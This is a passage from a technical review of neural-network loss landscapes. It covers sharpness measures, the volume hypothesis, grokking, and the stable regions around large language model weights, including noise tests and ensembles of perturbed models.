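Kwon and colleagues (2021) proposed adaptive sharpness, which measures how much the loss can rise when each weight changes in proportion to its size. In the toy network, changes of up to 10% can raise the product ab to 1.21 and the loss to 0.044, starting from either (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). The same correction works for the Hessian. Multiplying each entry by the sizes of the two weights it refers to gives a matrix of 2s at every point in the valley, so the largest eigenvalue is always 4.

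A classifier's adaptive sharpness can still be reduced without changing its predicted classes. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its last layer makes it more confident, which drives both the cross-entropy loss and the adaptive sharpness towards zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measured sharpness after dividing the outputs for each image by their standard deviation across the classes.

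"A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization" tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts generalisation in networks trained from scratch on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and in pretrained image and language models after fine-tuning. It compared only networks with the same architecture and training examples, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the sharper network of every pair has the higher test error and −1 if it always has the lower one. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of regularisation and data augmentation, the correlation was close to zero or negative. In several settings, the sharper networks did better on images or text unlike the training data.

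Sharpness correlated more reliably with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. This could explain why earlier studies of smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and house-number photographs found a strong link. When a higher learning rate both flattens solutions and improves generalisation, flatness will appear to predict generalisation. The link can reverse when a higher learning rate hurts generalisation. *Rényi Sharpness* proposes another measure and reports a strong correlation with generalisation, but adaptive sharpness had also looked promising before Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on a wider range of networks.

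### Points flatter than any good solution

Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Flatland*, examined what happens when training reaches the lowest possible sharpness, which would be the goal if flatness were desirable in itself. They trained image classifiers on sets of 5,000 images by gradient descent, using every image at each step, and chose the largest step size that still allowed convergence. Their method doubles the step while the resulting loss is acceptable and halves it when it is not. It accepts temporary rises in the loss, which allows larger steps.

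With squared error and K classes, the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian) cannot fall below 2/K, which is 0.2 for ten classes. The last layer adds an adjustable constant, or bias, to each of the K outputs, and the second derivative of the loss with respect to each bias is 2/K, whatever the other weights are. These second derivatives lie on the Hessian's diagonal, and the largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry.

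Many runs reached this minimum, some within the first 100 steps. Those early runs got stuck at the loss of a network that guesses. In at least one layer, more than 95% of the neurons had stopped responding, and the gradients for the hidden layers were tiny. The Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so these points were saddles. The toy network has a similar saddle at the origin, where the largest eigenvalue is 2, lower than at any solution.

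Galli and colleagues then kept the step size below K. Gradient descent with step size η tends to keep the sharpness at or below about 2/η, so a smaller step lets training reach slightly sharper valleys. With the step size limited this way, runs that had been stuck reached low training loss and good test accuracy.

The result is a strong argument against minimising sharpness for its own sake. It is weaker evidence on whether flat solutions generalise better than sharp ones, because the flattest points were not solutions. Galli and colleagues themselves warn against comparing the flatness of points with different training losses.

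### Guessing networks instead of training them

The volume hypothesis predicts that a network chosen at random from all those that fit the training data should generalise about as well as a trained one. This prediction does not depend on any measure of sharpness. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* provided an early hint that it might hold by comparing networks trained with 13 optimisers, two of which did not use gradients. The networks differed somewhat in how well they generalised, but all did far better than a linear model.

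Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), removed the optimiser almost entirely. Their "guess and check" method draws all the weights at random, keeps the network if it classifies every training example correctly, and otherwise draws again. The proportion of kept networks that generalise well therefore estimates the proportion of the fitting volume that such networks occupy. With few training examples, Chiang and colleagues found that methods without gradients reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's, and they concluded that the optimiser has only a secondary effect on generalisation.

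The method works only with very little data. A random rule for sorting images into two classes gets all n training examples right with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in four billion for 32 examples. The number of guesses needed also grows exponentially for networks, although they are not random rules.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argued that the comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues drew each starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes the outputs very large. Once such a network classifies the training examples correctly, its loss and gradients are close to zero, so SGD barely changes the weights any further. Guess and check is unaffected, because scaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change the predicted class.

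Peleg and Hein used SGD and guess and check to collect 2,000 networks each that correctly classified 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD's networks had an average test accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, and guess and check did not improve. They also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, and although these already classified every training image correctly, further training improved the test accuracy of almost all of them. In this experiment, the networks that generalise best fill only a small part of the fitting volume, contrary to the volume hypothesis.

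To separate the effects of optimiser and architecture, they varied the size of the networks:

| Change to the network | Guess and check | SGD | Source of the change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider layers | About the same accuracy | More accurate | Optimiser |
| More layers | Less accurate | Less accurate or unchanged | Architecture |

In Peleg and Hein's experiments, the probability that a random network fits the data stayed the same as width increased but fell with depth. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since their training sets had at most a few dozen images. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that in matrix factorisation, a simpler model, guess and check generalises worse as width increases but better as depth increases. Width did not help guess and check in either study, but the results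 for depth differ, so the effect of architecture depends on the problem.

### Larger training sets

*High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion from Peleg and Hein. Using simulation methods from physics on larger training sets, it found that in many cases typical low-loss networks generalised at least as well as networks from carefully tuned SGD. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the results differed because of the amount of training data.

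They studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and trained them on up to 600 images. Guessing would be hopeless here, so they estimated the number of weight settings with each combination of training and test accuracy using the Wang–Landau algorithm:

1. Start with the same estimated count for every combination of accuracies.
2. Flip a few weights at random. Always accept the change if it leads to a combination with a lower estimated count. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the current estimate divided by the new one.
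3. Multiply the estimate for the combination where the walk now stands by a fixed factor, which discourages the walk from coming back.
4. When the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, reduce the factor and continue.

The walk visits common combinations more often, which raises their estimates until it visits them no more often than the others. The final estimates are proportional to the true counts. For the smallest network, the table compares the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit every training image with the accuracy of gradient descent. The last column is the error rate at that most common accuracy divided by gradient descent's error rate.

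| Images | Training examples | Typical fitting network | Gradient descent | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

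The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training set grew, and Pakman and colleagues think this resolves the conflict. The results on the clothing images support them. On the digits, however, the gap in percentage points shrank partly because both methods were approaching 100% accuracy. The ratio of the typical fitting network's errors to those of gradient descent was higher with 600 examples than with 30 for all three architectures. Networks with real-valued weights may also behave differently.

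More data changes which regions are large. A region that fits 30 images may be wide only because 30 images impose few constraints, and more images can eliminate most of it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025, not the paper by Dinh and colleagues) uses this to explain why networks trained on little data generalise poorly. Training on a small dataset finds the solutions with the largest volume in that dataset's landscape, but solutions that generalise better may have a small volume there.

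### The probability of drawing a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the region around one network at a time. They include a nearby network in the region if its predicted probabilities, and those of every network on the straight line between the two, differ from the original's by less than a small amount on average. They define the region's size as the probability that a random initialisation lands in it. This avoids the infinite volumes that Dinh and colleagues found, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

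The basic method of estimating a region's volume is to pick random directions and measure the distance r to the region's edge in each. In D dimensions, the ordinary volume is proportional to the average of rᴰ. With a million weights, if the region extends 1% further in one direction than in another, the longer direction contributes 10⁴³²¹ times as much. The few longest directions therefore dominate the average, and random sampling almost never finds them. Scherlis and Belrose report that estimates from this method are typically millions of orders of magnitude too low. They improved the estimates by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling, but they do not know how close the results are to the true volume.

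For Pythia-31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimated a probability of one in 10 to the power of 360 million. Expressed as a description length, following Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, that is about 39 bits per weight. A common number format stores each weight in 32 bits, so either the estimate is still far too low or the trained weights have values that random initialisation rarely produces.

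Comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute numbers. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier with 3.4 million weights normally, and trained another to also do badly on a separate set of images. The second network fitted its training data but generalised worse. Its region was larger than the first network's for much of training, became smaller only around the time it began to do much worse on new images, and was still smaller at the end. Volume therefore tracked overfitting in this case, but a larger region did not mean a better network at every stage of training.

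Scherlis and Belrose also distinguish several versions of the volume hypothesis. In the strongest, training ends at each setting of the weights with a probability proportional to its probability at initialisation times e^(−loss). They think this is probably false for real networks, and consider it more realistic that training ends in each low-loss region with a probability proportional to the size of its catchment area, the set of starting points from which training leads to it. A narrow valley can have a large catchment area. Peleg and Hein's experiment is good evidence against the strongest version, but it does not test the catchment version, because guess and check measures only the low-loss regions themselves. The entropic force from minibatch noise could also push training towards wide regions.

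### Local flatness and global connections

Flatness and volume describe the surroundings of one solution. Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues asked in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021) whether the relationship between separate solutions predicts generalisation better. They trained thousands of networks, mostly ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, while varying width, batch size and the amount and quality of the data. They measured the Hessian at each solution, used Garipov and colleagues' Bézier curve to search for a low-loss path between pairs of solutions, and calculated how similar the outputs of separate runs were.

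The networks fell into four groups:

| Surroundings of the solution | Barrier on the curve between runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Yes | High training loss |
| Sharp | No | High training loss |
| Flat | Yes | Low training loss, lower test accuracy |
| Flat | No | Low training loss, highest test accuracy when the runs' outputs were similar |

The two flat groups had almost the same Hessian eigenvalues in places where their test accuracy differed, so local flatness could not distinguish them, but connectivity could. This contrast was clearest when Yang and colleagues gave some training images random labels. As they raised the proportion to 60%, the curvature at well-trained solutions hardly changed, but the barriers between solutions grew. With 10% random labels, some narrow networks did better at sharp points with a higher training loss than at flat points with a loss near zero.

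Connectivity was not a reliable guide to generalisation either. With more training data, test accuracy improved even though curvature and barriers both increased. Only the similarity between runs changed in the expected direction, rising as accuracy rose. Some of that similarity comes from accuracy. Two networks that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of images, while two that are each 60% accurate may agree on as few as 20%. The barrier measurements are also less certain than the curvature measurements, because a search that uses one simple kind of curve can miss a path with lower loss.

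### Grokking

On some tasks, such as addition modulo 97, networks generalise only long after they have fitted the training data, a delay known as grokking. In the standard experiment, a small transformer learns from a random half of the 9,409 possible sums and is tested on the other half, the validation set.

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* explains the delay before a network generalises by separating the low-loss region for the training sums from the low-loss region for the validation sums. A network generalises if its weights lie in both. Training first moves the weights into the training region, but they may still be outside the overlap. Because cross-entropy stays above zero even when every answer is right, the weights keep moving and may reach the overlap later. The two regions depend on the data and the architecture, while the learning rate and weight decay affect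 only the route the weights take through them.

To test this, the researchers changed only how they divided the sums. Since a + b equals b + a, they always put both orders of a sum in the same half. They kept the network, settings and approximate number of training sums the same, but validation accuracy stayed low in ten runs with different seeds and splits. Grokking gradually returned as they reduced the share of pairs kept together to about 70%.

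The experiment shows that the choice of training data can prevent grokking, but the network may have too little information to learn the rule, which is a simpler explanation than the shape of the regions. Under a random split, the training set includes at least one order of about three quarters of the distinct sums, compared with only half when both orders stay together. The researchers describe the new split as carrying less effective information.

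They could not measure the overlap of the regions directly, so they trained networks on increasingly large tables of powers, xʸ modulo 1997, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. As the tables grew, fewer combinations led to memorisation without generalisation, and training and validation accuracy rose together in more of them. Greater overlap between the two regions could explain this, but so could the rule being easier to learn from larger training sets.

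## Low-loss regions around the weights of large language models

The image classifiers in most of the earlier experiments each learned one task, so researchers studied one loss at each point in parameter space. A language model first learns to predict text, which is called pretraining, and the same weights can then be used for arithmetic, programming and many other tasks. Researchers can therefore compare the loss landscapes of many tasks around a single point. They can also study how the region around a solution changes with model size, because developers release families of similar models with half a billion to tens of billions of weights.

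In work on large language models, "basin" usually means a neighbourhood of one set of weights in which the model's scores stay about the same. This doesn't meet the strict definition, which requires low loss on the straight line between any two solutions in the basin, so "stable region" is a safer name.

### Scores that hold steady and then collapse

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to chat models with seven or eight billion weights. Each weight changed by an independent, normally distributed random number multiplied by a noise size α. The researchers then scored the altered models on general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and the refusal of harmful requests. As α grew, the scores stayed nearly constant and then collapsed. These are the programming scores of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese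 company Alibaba, along one random direction:

| Noise size | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 88% | 89% | 86% | 80% | 74% | 45% | 0% |

The refusal score stayed at 100% up to a noise size of 0.001, while mathematics stayed at 84% and general knowledge at 76% up to 0.0015. The width of the stable region depended on both the ability and the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, programming was the most fragile ability, while a Mistral model of similar size lost its refusals at unusually low noise levels.

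The stable region also grew with model size. Qwen2.5-0.5B had no flat floor, and its scores changed smoothly, as they do in small image classifiers. The region around Qwen2.5-32B was nearly twice as wide as the one around Qwen2.5-7B.

Adding noise of size 0.003 to each of seven billion weights moves the model a distance of 0.003 × √7,000,000,000, or about 251, so tiny changes to individual weights add up to a large distance. Different random directions gave nearly identical curves, but this does not mean that the region is round, since random steps near a wedge also give similar curves.

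### Testing the share of stable directions

A few random directions cannot show how common stable directions are, so Chen and colleagues used the Clopper–Pearson test:

1. Draw n random directions independently, and count the number x that leave the score unchanged.
2. For each possible true share p of stable directions, calculate the probability of getting x or more successes.
3. Take as the lower limit the p for which this probability is 0.5%. With any smaller share, the observed result would be even less likely.
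4. Find an upper limit in the same way from the probability of x or fewer successes. The two limits form an interval with 99% confidence.

Chen and colleagues used 100,000 samples to estimate the share of stable directions, in which the model keeps its score. With that many samples, about 90,250 successes are enough to establish with 99% confidence that at least 90% of directions are stable. Ten successes in ten trials would establish only that at least 59% are. For Qwen2.5-7B on the refusal benchmark, they concluded with the same confidence that more than 90% of directions are stable at a noise size of 0.01, and more than 65% at 0.02.

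These noise sizes are hard to reconcile with their other measurements. The programming score had already fallen to zero at 0.006, and they describe the refusal score as constant only up to 0.001. The two experiments may have used different scales. The test supports the claim that most directions are stable at some noise size, but that size is uncertain.

### Steep directions inside the stable region

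Chen and colleagues also searched for the most damaging direction. They took gradient steps to find a displacement of the weights that raised the loss, keeping it the same length as a random displacement. Along the resulting direction, every score had already collapsed at the shortest distance they plotted.

A region can be stable in most directions even if the loss rises sharply in one, because a random move of length 251 typically shifts the weights by only 0.003 along any one such direction.

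Fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction that is neither random nor the worst case. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version had a profile much like that of a random direction. Fine-tuning on general instructions that differed from the model's earlier training data gave a narrower profile. Fine-tuning on harmful material quickly removed the model's refusals, although its other abilities stayed intact along the same direction. The same weights can therefore be well inside the stable region for one ability and close to the edge for another.

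Stability under random noise does imply some protection in every direction, but very little. Suppose that a model with noise of size σ in its weights has an average score of p, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the original weights move a distance r in any direction, the average score under the same noise is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This is an established theorem about adding noise to a function, which Chen and colleagues applied to weights. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, a move of 0.003 guarantees a score of 0.61, and a move of 0.01 guarantees only 0.02. The guarantee thus runs out at a distance about 25,000 times shorter than the random displacements of length 251. Even the shortest fine-tuning run that Chen and colleagues measured moved the weights by 0.07.

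### Flat scores and smooth likelihood

The floor is flat partly because each answer is marked as right or wrong. Suppose noise lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.6. A model that always gives its most likely answer still gets the question right, but its cross-entropy loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51. When Chen and colleagues used a score based on likelihood, the landscape of Qwen2.5-7B was smooth, with no sudden edge.

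Jin, Yang and colleagues also found a smooth, shallow parabola when they plotted this model's likelihood loss along a fine-tuning direction in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026). Random noise in the weights raised the loss most on difficult problems. A model's score on easy questions may therefore stay stable while its errors on hard ones grow.

Chen and colleagues reply that the stable region reflects more than a threshold on probabilities. They gave noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B the same harmful request, with each copy always choosing the most likely next word. The wording of the answers changed, so the noise had changed which words were most likely, but every copy still refused. This is only one request, and a refusal may be easier to preserve than a long calculation.

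Training can also widen the region as measured by likelihood. Chen and colleagues pretrained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights in the usual way, and another by computing each gradient at a noisy copy of the weights. These are their losses on text under different amounts of noise:

| Training method | No noise | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 3.13 | 3.68 | 7.41 |
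| With noisy weights | 3.11 | 3.13 | 3.19 | 3.52 |

In a longer pair of runs, the researchers then fine-tuned both models on instructions. The loss on the original kind of text rose from 2.94 to 3.49 for the ordinary model, and from 2.97 to 3.37 for the model with the wider region. The wider region came with less forgetting, but also a slightly higher loss before fine-tuning. Because the researchers widened the region deliberately, this is better evidence that width reduces forgetting than a correlation between models would be, though it comes from a very small language model.

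### Noise that improves a score

Noise sometimes makes a model better at a task. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, define the solution density as the probability that this happens by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where s is the score on the task and ε is Gaussian noise, here of size 0.001 for each weight. They measured it in Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. These are the shares of 500 noisy copies that did at least as well as the original, which corresponds to a margin of zero:

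| Task | 0.5 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0% | 64% |
| Countdown | 8% | 60% |

Gan and Isola conclude that large pretrained models are surrounded by a "thicket" of networks that are better at particular tasks. A flatter landscape could explain much of the increase at zero margin, where any improvement counts. For a smooth loss, curvature makes noise of size σ change the loss by an average of about ½σ² times the sum of the Hessian eigenvalues. The slope adds a random change, equally likely to be up or down, with a typical size of σ times the length of the gradient. Nearly every noisy copy is worse when the curvature term is much larger than the slope term, but about half are better, though possibly by very little, when it is much smaller.

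Ties also count as successes, and the models sampled their answers, so an unchanged model tested twice would match or beat its first score at least half the time. The 64% share is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Solution density also rose with model size when success required a positive margin, including a 5% gain in accuracy, and this is stronger evidence.

The improvements were mostly specialised. Gan and Isola ranked 500 noisy copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story ordering and chemistry, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. Agreement fell as the models grew, and some copies that were good at mathematics did badly at chemistry. Chance could also contribute to this pattern. If noise hardly affects a large model's true abilities, the small differences between its copies' scores are mostly luck, which does not carry over from one task to another.

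Gan and Isola investigated where thickets come from by training a small network to continue curves and testing noisy copies of it on a straight line. Without pretraining, none of 1,000 copies continued the line well. When they pretrained the network on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, its copies produced many different continuations, some close to the line. When they pretrained it on lines alone, the original network was already almost perfect, so noise could not improve it. This suggests that pretraining on varied data leaves a network at a compromise between tasks, with better solutions for each task nearby.

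### Voting among the best guesses

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method that uses no gradients:

1. Make 5,000 noisy copies of the model, with noise sizes of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score each copy on 200 training problems.
3. Keep the best 50 copies.
4. Give each new problem to all 50, and take the most common answer.

They compared it with PPO and GRPO, two common forms of reinforcement learning, and with evolution strategies, which repeatedly add noise to the weights and move them towards the better copies. All of these methods used the same amount of training computation. These are the percentages of GSM8K test problems solved:

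| Method | Answers per problem | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 39.9 | 79.8 | 82.9 |
| Original model, voting | 50 | 41.0 | 82.5 | 81.4 |
| PPO | 1 | 43.2 | 83.1 | 88.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 48.4 | 83.2 | 87.0 |
| Evolution strategies | 1 | 42.6 | 85.8 | 87.2 |
| Best 50 random guesses, voting | 50 | 54.1 | 87.1 | 89.5 |
| Evolution strategies, voting | 50 | 61.2 | 87.9 | 90.2 |

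The comparison with the single-answer methods favours random guessing because, as Gan and Isola acknowledge, voting alone often helps. When evolution strategies also used voting among 50 answers, they beat random guessing on GSM8K for all six models tested. Results on Countdown were mixed. With OLMo3-7B, random guessing reached 85.0% and evolution strategies with voting reached 75.6%, but with Qwen2.5-3B, random guessing reached 58.4% and evolution strategies with voting reached 61.9%.

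Voting among 50 answers from the original model helped much less than voting among the selected copies, so the noise and the selection contribute to the gain. In earlier experiments with image classifiers, networks sampled around one solution were too alike to make strong ensembles. But those samples were not selected for a new task, and the classifiers had already been trained on the task being tested.

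Part of the ensemble's gain came from correcting the format of answers. In the test of Qwen2.5-3B, an answer counted only if it appeared after a particular symbol. The ensemble fixed the format of answers that were already right on 19.0% of the test problems and solved another 12.3% that the original model had got wrong, so formatting accounted for about three fifths of the gross gain. The ensemble also failed on 0.7% of the problems that the original had solved, measured as a share of the whole test. Gan and Isola found that much of GRPO's gain came from formatting too.

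A single network can keep most of the ensemble's improvement. After fine-tuning on answers from the 50 best copies, Qwen2.5-3B solved 84.3% of the problems, compared with 87.1% for the ensemble and 79.8% for the original model.

### Testing the best guesses again

When many noisy copies are tested, the best scores partly reflect luck. If 5,000 copies each had an 80% chance of solving any given problem, independently of one another, the best 50 would average about 87.5% on a set of 200 problems. Gan and Isola tested their ensembles on separate problems, so luck in the selection does not explain their final results, but some of the selected copies may be no better than the original.

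Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, repeated the search with 18 language models. They made 300 noisy copies at each of several noise sizes, chose the 20 that did best on 32 problems, and tested each of the 20 individually on 64 other problems. A copy counted as an expert only if it wrote fluently and beat the original model by at least 10 percentage points on those 64 problems.

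On GSM8K, an average of 20% of the selected copies passed. The results varied widely:

| Model | Selected copies that passed |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before chat training | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 12% |
| Ten other models | At most 3% each |

The low shares are hard to distinguish from chance, because a copy with a true accuracy of 80%, the same as the original's, would gain ten points on 64 problems about 2% of the time. The criterion also excludes smaller improvements that could still help an ensemble, and a model that already solves more than 90% of the problems cannot produce an expert. The test therefore does not refute that solution density grows with model size within the Qwen2.5 family, but it does show that size alone does not determine whether random guessing finds a large improvement.

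The search did much worse on nine other behaviours, such as answering in French, writing like a pirate, copying the input and applying a letter cipher. On average, only 1.3% of the selected copies passed. Gröger and colleagues explain the difference by how precisely a model must change to produce each behaviour. They trained a small set of constants to add to the model's internal signals, then measured how far they could scale or rotate these constants before half the gain disappeared. For the quarter of model–behaviour pairs that tolerated the least change, adding random noise to the weights never produced an expert. For the most tolerant quarter, it produced at least one expert in 17% of the pairs.

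### How batch size shapes the region during pretraining

The region around a pretrained model also depends on the path pretraining took. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, followed models with 93 and 170 million weights and plotted their likelihood loss along a fixed random direction. The landscape was very sharp soon after training began and then became flatter. A high learning rate during the sharp stage caused jumps in the loss, which would explain why developers raise the learning rate gradually at the start.

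Batch size mattered more later in training. After 20,480 steps, small batches had produced wider regions with a higher loss than large batches had. The batches ranged from 0.49 million to 7.8 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

Zhou and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which training eventually settles into one of several minima, in proportion to exp(−F/τ). For a minimum with loss L and Hessian H,

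F = L + (τ/2) ln det H,

where the noise strength τ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The second term is the same entropic effect that pushes weights towards the wide parts of a level valley. Suppose one minimum has a loss 0.01 higher than another, but its curvature is 2% lower in each of 1,000 directions. The two are equally likely when τ is about 0.001. Stronger noise favours the wider minimum, and weaker noise favours the deeper one.

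At equal numbers of steps, the runs with the largest batches trained on 160 billion tokens and those with the smallest on only 10 billion, so the extra data could have lowered the loss. But dividing the learning rate by 16 partway through a run had almost the same effect on the loss as multiplying the batch size by 16. This supports the explanation based on noise, because lowering the learning rate requires no extra data.

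This does not show that the wide and deep regions are separate. The formula assumes separate minima and enough time to move between them, and Zhou and colleagues did not look for barriers. When they increased the batch size partway through training, the loss curves eventually merged, no matter when they did this. Training with small batches had evidently not trapped the weights at a high loss. They say that their theory does not fully explain the merging. One continuous region could produce it, but so could separate regions with similar losses.

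### From one model's surroundings to another model

Chen and colleagues measured a distance of 1,821 between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another pretrained model from the same family. Random noise of length 251 moves the first model a distance of only about 0.003 towards the second. A noise test therefore gives almost no information about the loss along the line between them, even close to the first model.

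The toy networks show that adding local noise cannot, in general, reveal whether solutions are connected. Noise of size 0.1 on every weight raises the loss to 0.0201 on average for the one-neuron network at (1, 1) and to 0.0202 for the two-neuron network at (1, 1, 0, 0). Yet only the two-neuron network has a zero-loss path to the solution with both signs reversed.

Noise tests are somewhat more relevant to models fine-tuned from the same weights, which usually stay much closer together. The official long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B is at a distance of 152 from the original, and ordinary instruction tuning moved the model by about 3 or less. But a distance shorter than 251 does not guarantee that a model keeps its abilities, because fine-tuning does not move in a random direction. Gröger and colleagues tested connections more directly, between versions of their trained constants that came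 from different random seeds. On the straight line between two versions, the worst-performing point typically kept 99% of the gain. Both versions adapted the same frozen model, so the result concerns two ways of adjusting one solution.

Evidence that low-loss paths connect separately trained language models has to come from measuring the loss along those paths, as with blends of aligned Pythia models and curved paths between GPT-2 models trained with different optimisers. A wide stable region around each model would make the ends of a path less sensitive to random errors in the weights, but it would not show that a low-loss path exists.
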